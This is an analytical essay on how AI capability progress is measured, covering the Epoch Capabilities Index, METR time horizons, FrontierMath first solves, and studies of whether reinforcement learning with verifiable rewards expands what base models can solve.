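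Dickens's mathematical examples are weaker. He writes that AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic in 2021, but models of that time got many sums right, so AI has improved at a skill it already had. He also contrasts the AI of mid-2025, good enough to help with homework, with the AI of August 2026, which he says answers century-old conjectures every week. This makes the change look more sudden than it was, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, already scored 25% on FrontierMath's research-level problems in Epoch AI's tests. In a footnote, Dickens adds that almost all of the AI proofs have been counterexamples. A counterexample can be very hard to find, but it is a single object that other people can check, whereas a positive proof has to cover every case.

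Earlier models could complete some computer tasks, even though computer use looks like a recent skill. Kirgis writes that models can now "sort of" use a computer and previously couldn't, and that agents that answer email and work through clumsy office software weren't really feasible six months before his post. But Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite the original results on two benchmarks of this skill, where earlier agents had some success. A GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the web tasks in WebArena, compared with 78.24% for people, and the best configuration on the desktop tasks of OSWorld stayed below 12.2%, compared with 72.4% for people. An assistant that fails seven times out of eight is useless, so the skill was new to users even though researchers had already seen agents complete some of the tasks.

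The examples show that AI does sometimes gain new abilities, but they are weaker evidence about the future because Dickens chose them from skills AI had already gained. Suppose someone in 2021 had listed 20 things AI couldn't do, and five of them had become possible by 2026. That record would help forecast the other 15. If the list had been 500 items long, the same five successes would support a much more modest forecast, and we can't tell from the successes alone which case we are in. Some long-awaited improvements have not come. Kirgis recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said hallucination (confident false statements) would be solved by now, and reports that GPT-5.4 hallucinated more than GPT-5.2 on a test that let models decline to answer.

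The skills that arrived, code and mathematics, are easy to check automatically and are covered by huge amounts of written material, and developers worked hard on both. Strategic planning can't be checked so easily, and the electrical work that Dickens thinks robots might do better than the best humans by 2029 also needs hardware and physical practice. He says he is not strongly predicting that AI will gain new skills, or in what order, but elsewhere in the post he writes that extrapolating correctly means expecting AI to soon learn the things it is bad at. The record supports the expectation that some further skills will arrive, but it doesn't show that any particular one will arrive soon.

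### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A trend line relies on measurements instead of chosen examples, but few benchmarks remain difficult long enough to produce one. Epoch AI notes that by the time GPT-5 came out, models scored close to 100% on most of the tests where GPT-3 had achieved a meaningful score. On HumanEval, Codex scored 28.8%, while OpenAI's later o4-mini scored 99%. Epoch AI therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

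The statistical method resembles one from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapted it to AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation behind the current index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A fitting procedure searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. This works only because many models have taken several of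 the same tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

How much a model's score rises as it becomes more capable depends partly on the benchmark's slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

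A model can rise slightly on the index without succeeding at harder tasks. The fitting procedure uses only a model's total score on each benchmark, so a model that improves from 39% to 59% on WeirdML gets the same credit whether it solved new tasks or solved the old ones more often.

A large rise on Epoch AI's index, however, can't come from perfecting performance on easy benchmarks, because a benchmark near its ceiling has little influence on the result. Epoch AI's assumptions about noise imply that a benchmark's weight in placing a model is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's expected score. A benchmark therefore counts about a thirteenth as much at an expected score of 98% as it would at 50%. On Epoch AI's later figures, GPT-4 stood at 126 on its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. These values correspond to expected scores of about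 2% and 97% on the ARC-AGI curve. The models of 2026 must have succeeded on tests that GPT-4 almost always failed in a single attempt. The index doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would have succeeded with 1,000 attempts.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for changes in the index's growth. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record when they came out. A line with one bend fitted these records better than a straight one. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the frontier rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Epoch AI repeated the fit on resampled data and found a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor, so the size of the change is much less certain than its direction.

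Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated start of the acceleration. The 90% interval for that start date ends on 19 August, which is also before the release.

The early date may be partly due to the method, which required the two segments to meet and so couldn't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI later reported separate trends, with the frontier gaining 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, while non-reasoning models gained 6. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early 2024, roughly seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. A jump in September 2024 followed by faster growth could therefore show up in the fit as a bend in spring.

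The same figures show signs of a real speed-up before September. The best score of a non-reasoning model hardly moved in the year between GPT-4 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus (126.5, February 2024), then rose to 137.6 over the following year, with GPT-4.5. The first 3.5 points of that gain came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The flat year may reflect measurement error, since GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130. Reasoning models may also have helped developers train the later non-reasoning ones. Even so, these figures are a reason not to credit reasoning models with the whole acceleration.

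Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight growth curves to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later data. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off lead and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The report makes only cautious claims about the cause. Within a few months, developers had begun to use more computation on each answer, rely more on reinforcement learning, and train models to write out their reasoning, so a trend line can't separate the effects of these changes.

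The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that there was only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy. Newport's version of the claim predicts faster progress in the areas developers train for, and these results fit that prediction. They are weak evidence for it, however, because few of the available measures cover other subjects.

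The index has kept rising at a similar pace. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, close to the trend line for earlier reasoning models. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. That estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models. METR thought the public had to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

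### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures progress in a unit that people already understand. Skilled people attempt a set of software and research tasks, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of each task's length. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the human working time, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance is 50%. The equation is nearly the same as the one for the ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

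In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, which is within the range METR considers usable. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Globaia gives a top reading of roughly 17 hours for April 2026 and notes that METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable.

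Horizons above 16 hours are hard to measure because there are too few suitable tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks on both sides of that point, including long ones that the model often fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, its horizon depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve, and one more success or failure can move the result by hours. The uncertainty was considerable even in the middle of the range. In METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, Grok 4's horizon was 110 minutes, with an interval from 48 to 232 minutes.

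Estimates of the pace also vary. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* estimates from METR's revised data, Time Horizon 1.1, that horizons are growing roughly tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's own doubling time of 89 days since 2024 implies seventeenfold growth a year, but its figure of 131 days since 2023 implies sevenfold. Changes to the tasks also affect the estimates. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 had 25 times the horizon of GPT-4 on the older task set, but the January 2026 values put the ratio at 61. A correction in March 2026 then lowered recent values by up to 20%. All these figures show very fast growth, but a twofold difference between two sets of estimates may come from METR's choices rather than from the models.

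Zhu and Cai point out that the tasks are comparatively clean and that human working time is only a proxy for a task's complexity. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily be left to work unsupervised for 12 hours.

### How much compounding reliability explains

A longer horizon need not involve any new skill. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the simplest case in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

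chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

Under this model, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes corresponds to an 82% chance of getting through any one minute of work, and GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes corresponds to a 99.7% chance. The whole increase could come from fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

If the failure rate is constant, as Ord's model assumes, an agent's horizon at 80% success should be about a third (0.32) of its horizon at 50%. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the time horizon at METR, found 80% horizons about a fifth as long. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than the model predicts, with agents failing more short tasks and completing more long ones. Tasks that differ in their failure rates would produce this pattern, and so would a set in which some short tasks contain a step the agent can't perform. Ord's model is a reasonable first approximation, but it doesn't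 explain this pattern, which bears on whether agents lack particular skills.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested compounding on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. Each turn, the model had to look up the words it was shown and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. With written reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps. Since every step is just a lookup and an addition, these are gains in reliability alone, and they can be very large.

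The experiment also showed that mistakes are not independent, because models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in their input. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason largely avoided it. So part of the gain in reliability came from a change in how models respond to their own mistakes, which some people would call a new skill.

Neither study divides METR's growth into a share for reliability and a share for new abilities. According to Zhu and Cai, Kwa and colleagues credited the gains partly to reliability and adaptation to mistakes, and partly to reasoning and tool use. If models had only become more reliable at tasks they sometimes solved, repeated attempts at the same task should agree more often as scores improve. Kirgis and colleagues checked this on GAIA, a benchmark of questions requiring reasoning and web search. Accuracy rose a great deal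 across models while overall consistency stayed flat, but that measure also includes how similar the attempts were in method and cost, which matters less here. Agreement on outcomes improved, but more slowly than accuracy. We would expect this if models went from sometimes to always solving some tasks and from never to sometimes solving others, but the result doesn't give the exact proportion of each.

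### Scales without natural units

All of these trend lines depend on a choice of scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that, in theory, a ten-point gain on the index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in the horizon. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 sounds routine as a five-point gain on the index. It sounds revolutionary in hours, because the horizon grew from about five to about 12, a larger increase than all earlier AI research had achieved.

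Capability has no natural unit, so neither scale is the true one. The spacing of ECI points comes from the S-shaped curve in the equation, which is assumed to have the same basic shape for every benchmark. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The models would mostly stay in the same order, but estimates of how much faster progress has become might change.

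The tests also change with the models. Researchers write new benchmarks around what current models can almost do, and from 2024 on many of these involved mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If the new tests also separate models more sharply than the old ones did, the fitted line can bend upwards without any change in the underlying pace of improvement. METR's task set might have a similar problem, since it combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. The ECI and the time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but they could share this distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

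An older dispute involved the same problem. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that appeared suddenly as models grew, and called them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If all five tokens of an answer must be right, per-token accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95% give scores of 3%, 33% and 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

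Later work partly supports both sides. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the jumps fade when smaller models are first trained on the task. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. A smooth curve also doesn't rule out a new capability, because someone who needs the whole five-token answer still can't use a model that gets it right 3% of the time.

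### Counting problems that no model had solved

The choice of scale doesn't matter when one tracks which individual tasks are solved for the first time. FrontierMath suits this purpose. Its mathematics problems are difficult and mostly private, and their answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that a model won't guess by luck. When the benchmark appeared in late 2024, models solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Epoch AI, which runs it.

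Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examined the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on all of them 32 times and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could search the web.

| Runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
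| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the doubling before it. Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 would probably stay below 50% with any number of runs, but allowed that very slow growth might continue. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed. A success rate above 2.2% is therefore unlikely for any one of these problems. The sample is less informative about the other unsolved problems. Even if a quarter of all the unsolved problems were solvable with 100 more attempts, a random sample of ten would include none of them about one time in 20.

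Epoch AI also pooled all 127 of its runs across models. Together they had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Models from different developers mostly solved the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, since some problems require adapting obscure results, so those 14 may reflect the tool more than the model. Extrapolating generously, Epoch AI estimated that running all these models endlessly would solve no more than 70% of the problems.

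These counts provide a baseline for judging later scores on the same 290 problems. A model that scored 57% in a single run might have solved nothing new, because it could have reached that score by becoming reliable on the 165 problems already solved. A model that scored 70% would have solved about 203, at least 38 of them for the first time. Epoch AI, which proposed this comparison, would attribute a gain made up of previously solved problems to reliability alone, and would consider a gain made up largely of first solves a meaningful advance in capability.

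Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of FrontierMath problems, which it considered conservative, but its corrected edition of June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of them. Some problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 may therefore have been faulty, and a model may have answered some of them correctly without receiving credit. Anyone counting the problems that later models were the first to solve needs to rescore the older models too.

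The fourth and hardest tier shows the largest change. AI World reports that o4-mini had the best early score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored zero. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's prediction that even third-tier problems would "resist AIs for several years". The fourth tier originally had 50 problems, and the corrected edition has 43. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

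Corrections can't account for a rise of that size. Even if half of the original problems had been broken and the early models had failed all of those, their best score on the other half would have been only about 13%. Every problem in the corrected set now has at least one AI solution. The best early model solved about three, so most of the problems must have been first solved in the 14 months or so after the tier appeared.

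OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so problems first solved by other developers' models would be stronger evidence. The early models also made few attempts at the fourth tier, so they may have been able to solve some of its problems in a small share of attempts. Epoch AI could check this by giving o4-mini several thousand attempts at each of the 43 corrected problems.

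## Comparing a reasoning model with the base model it came from

The FrontierMath counts show that later models solve problems earlier ones couldn't, but not why, because successive commercial models usually differ in size, pretraining text and tools as well as in post-training. Researchers can isolate the effect of a single training stage by testing a model just before and after it. Several groups have done this for RLVR to see whether it gives a model new abilities or only sharpens existing ones.

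### One training update

The dominant algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO avoids that extra computation by comparing each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem.

An update begins with the model writing a group of answers to one problem, often eight. A checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage,

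A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and adjusts the model so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push. Practical versions also limit how far one update can move these probabilities.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
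|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

A single success among eight attempts gets a strong push. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure, and so carries any signal:

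1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

where p is the success rate of a single attempt. With groups of eight, the chance is 99% when p is one half. When p is 1 in 1,000, it is 0.8%, or about one group in 125. If a training run visits such a problem 20 times and p stays the same, there is an 85% chance that the model never once solves it.

The success rate may still change, however, because all problems share the same model parameters, so practice on easier problems can improve performance on harder ones. Cai and colleagues' proof covers only what a failed group contributes directly, and only for algorithms that compare answers within a group. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026; a different Chen from the lead author of the Codex paper) also trained models without comparing answers, giving each wrong answer a reward of −1. A failed group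 then makes the wrong answers less likely, although it doesn't indicate what the model should write instead.

### What base models solve with more attempts

Yue and colleagues made the best-known comparison. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained versions of these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two RLVR models with strong results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They tested the models on six benchmarks, from GSM8K's word problems to the 2024 AIME.

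For programming, the researchers tested Code-R1, which has 7 billion parameters, and DeepCoder, which has 14 billion, on LiveCodeBench, a set of 279 recent problems. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on other visual mathematics problems, leaving out multiple-choice questions. The temperature was 0.6 throughout, and answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, or about twice that for DeepCoder.

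In all three subjects, the trained models had higher pass@k scores when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started with a lead of up to about 30 points on the AIME, but the base models still overtook them.

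Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In the part of LiveCodeBench that they list, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20. They had 19 in common, so the trained model solved one problem that the base model had not, which could easily be luck, and missed four that the base model had solved.

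In a more controlled experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH with each of six algorithms and tested it on 821 others. Success on a single attempt more than doubled, from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. Pass@256 hardly changed. It rose slightly with three of the algorithms and fell with the other three, by at most 2.1 points. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models finished slightly above the base model at pass@256, which doesn't fit the paper's general statement that base models consistently do better when k is large. The experiment is still good evidence that reliability can improve a lot with almost no change in the boundary.

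The boundary did shrink when training continued for longer:

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model's score on Omni-MATH rose 3.2 points for a single attempt but fell 4.4 points at pass@256. Trained models also give less varied answers than their base models, which could explain some of the drop. But when Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until a trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved only slightly and still scored lower than the base model at large k.

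### Whether the reasoning was already there

A base model might reach the same answers as the trained model by different reasoning. Yue and colleagues examined this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to a text. A perplexity of 2 means the typical token had a probability of one half. They chose two AIME problems at random and collected 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more probable responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

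Two problems is a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 1 in 10,000, that token makes the whole solution 10,000 times less likely but raises the perplexity by less than 1%. This test would probably miss a new idea that comes at a single point in a solution.

Yue and colleagues also checked by hand whether the base models had merely guessed. They read the correct responses to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and reasoned soundly at least once on 24. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning on 23. For the AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without working. On the rest, they found sound reasoning from the base model on five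 of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and from the trained model on four of six. So most of the base model's successes on these problems were not just luck. The AIME sample is tiny, though, and the researchers had already removed the problems where luck was most likely.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled version's pass@k score was well above the base model's at every number of attempts tested.

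Distillation can succeed where RLVR has no signal because the student sees complete solutions, including ones it would almost never have written. This shows that post-training can widen a small model's boundary, but not where the teacher's ability came from. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was also trained with reinforcement learning, and its solutions may contain methods its base model already had, methods it learned in training, or both.

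### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check each solution three times, and reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority of checks, and all three.

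One example is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square and also made a mistake about where the diagonals cross, but it still got the correct answer, 480. Ordinary pass@k counts the problem as solved.

Wen and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-32B. As in Yue and colleagues' results, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook the trained model. By the stricter measure, the trained model led on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data.

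The trained model's advantage was much smaller on the other benchmarks. On MATH500 and AMC23, another set of contest problems, the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model had no advantage even by the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't prepare it for Minerva's physics and free-form answers.

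If solving a problem requires a sound argument, the AIME results are the best evidence here that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems its base model couldn't. But they cover only 60 problems and one pair of models, and they depend on the judge. Its instructions listed missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a short solution with the right idea could fail while a longer version passed. If training mainly taught the model to write out its steps, some of its lead reflects thoroughness rather than a wider range of solvable problems. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand and considered the judge fairly robust. Mathematicians who didn't know which model had written each solution could grade them more reliably.

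Wen and colleagues also explain mathematically why rewarding correct answers can improve a model's reasoning, even though only the answers are checked. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning gives it 10% of the time. In a large group of attempts, those with sound reasoning then have an average advantage of about +1.87, and those with flawed reasoning about −0.21. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, as long as it leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does.

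But the model must already produce some sound reasoning on a problem before training can make it more common. Wen and colleagues' theorem therefore describes something quite close to sharpening, applied to arguments instead of answers. Perhaps this is why later researchers cite the paper for opposite purposes. Cai and colleagues list it among the more optimistic studies, while Chen and colleagues list it among those that describe a shrinking boundary.

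### Longer and broader training

Alternatively, the models in these comparisons may have trained for too short a time, or on too narrow a range of problems. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and Diao's team suspected that earlier experiments had used a single subject, such as mathematics, and had ended before the models really began to explore. The team reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but acknowledged a drop in pass@k. These two findings are compatible with each other, and partly with those of Yue and colleagues, because a model can learn new ways to solve some problems while losing its rare successes on others.

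Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 was lower after 450 training steps than after 150. But they trained that model only on mathematics, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of more varied training.

Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained with reinforcement learning on both mathematics and code. Its developers reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench, where lucky guesses are unlikely. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with other models on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Together, the two results suggest that the outcome depends on the training recipe and the starting model, and that RLVR doesn't always leave the boundary unchanged.

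### Problems gained and lost

A drop in pass@256 is a net result, so it can hide gains. A model that learned to solve 20 new problems but could no longer solve 30 old ones would appear to have learned nothing. Chen and colleagues looked for such gains by following individual problems through training.

Chen and colleagues argue that most RLVR training goes to problems where it can't expand the range of what the model can solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is one in eight. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1.4 × 10^−15, so more training on the problem can't noticeably improve pass@256. It can still concentrate probability on a few favoured solutions and make others rarer, which they call overtraining.

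Researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. The share of training problems that it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on the Minerva and OlympiadBench benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. The average share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

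Chen and colleagues counted the individual problems solved in Minerva, OlympiadBench and the 2025 AIME, with 256 attempts per problem. The base model solved 711 of the 976 problems at least once and left 265 unsolved. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711, for a net loss of 114 problems.

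Some of these changes are noise. Of the 70 early gains, 43 were based on a single correct answer. Three had at least five correct answers, which would happen at most about 3% of the time if the model's success rate on the problem hadn't changed.

Chen and colleagues don't report retesting the base model on the 265 unsolved problems, but their pass@k curves can be used to estimate how many more it would have solved. The base model solved about 38 more problems across the three benchmarks with 256 attempts than with 128, so another 256 attempts might have added 30 or 40 without any training. This estimate is only approximate because the curves show the base model solving more problems than the count does. By this estimate, retesting alone could account for about half of the 70 early gains and nearly all of the 38 that remained at the end.

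The losses are more convincing. If nothing had changed, chance would produce about as many losses as gains, but there were four times as many losses. The base model had also solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. So training clearly made some problems harder for the model. It probably also made a few dozen others solvable for a while, but success rates on them were mostly still very low.

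Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates used the −1 rewards, so they worked by making wrong answers less likely. However, the model could already solve many of these problems given enough attempts. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

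Chen and colleagues' final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model already solves at least half the time. It raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, whereas a standard algorithm lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On MATH500 and Minerva, pass@256 rose by less than half a point. The only large gain in pass@256 was on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. They ran each method once. The results suggest that developers can avoid most of the narrowing, but are much weaker evidence that RLVR alone can expand the boundary.

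### Adding a teacher

Cai and colleagues supplied the missing signal with worked solutions from a teacher model. They let each model make 256 attempts at every training problem and recorded how many it needed for its first success. They then chose 20 to 43 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all. The teacher wrote solutions to these, each with a check halfway through and a brief look at an alternative approach. The model trained on the solutions and then went through ordinary GRPO on problems selected by difficulty. Cai and colleagues repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

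They tested the models on MATH500 and two years of the AIME. On average, the trained models' pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary RLVR. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

Cai and colleagues don't report what the teacher's solutions achieve without reinforcement learning, or what the same curriculum achieves without a teacher, so we can't tell how much the teacher and reinforcement learning each contributed. Their argument implies that the teacher was essential, because they introduced it to help with failed groups, which carry no signal. Yue and colleagues' distillation result also supports this view. But each student received only 60 to 103 worked solutions in total,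 which are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. The solutions may have taught it habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach, which GRPO then made more reliable.

Part of the gain may also come from elicitation, because some of the base models scored surprisingly low. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that Wen and colleagues relied on to judge AIME solutions, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on a single attempt in Cai and colleagues' tests. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7%, about half of what Yue and colleagues had measured. The test conditions may have hidden some of the models' ability, for example by cutting off long answers or rejecting their format. Training could then raise even pass@256 by teaching a model to meet those conditions.

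The results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this explanation. Ordinary RLVR, with no teacher, raised the model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME by 24.4 points, compared with 21.1 points from the curriculum. To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to test the base models under better conditions and then train one group with the teacher's solutions alone, one with the curriculum alone, and one with both.

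### From small open models to frontier models

Wen and colleagues point out that most RLVR studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. Their results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. DeepSeek found that applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model didn't work well, although the same approach had produced strong results with its much larger DeepSeek-V3.

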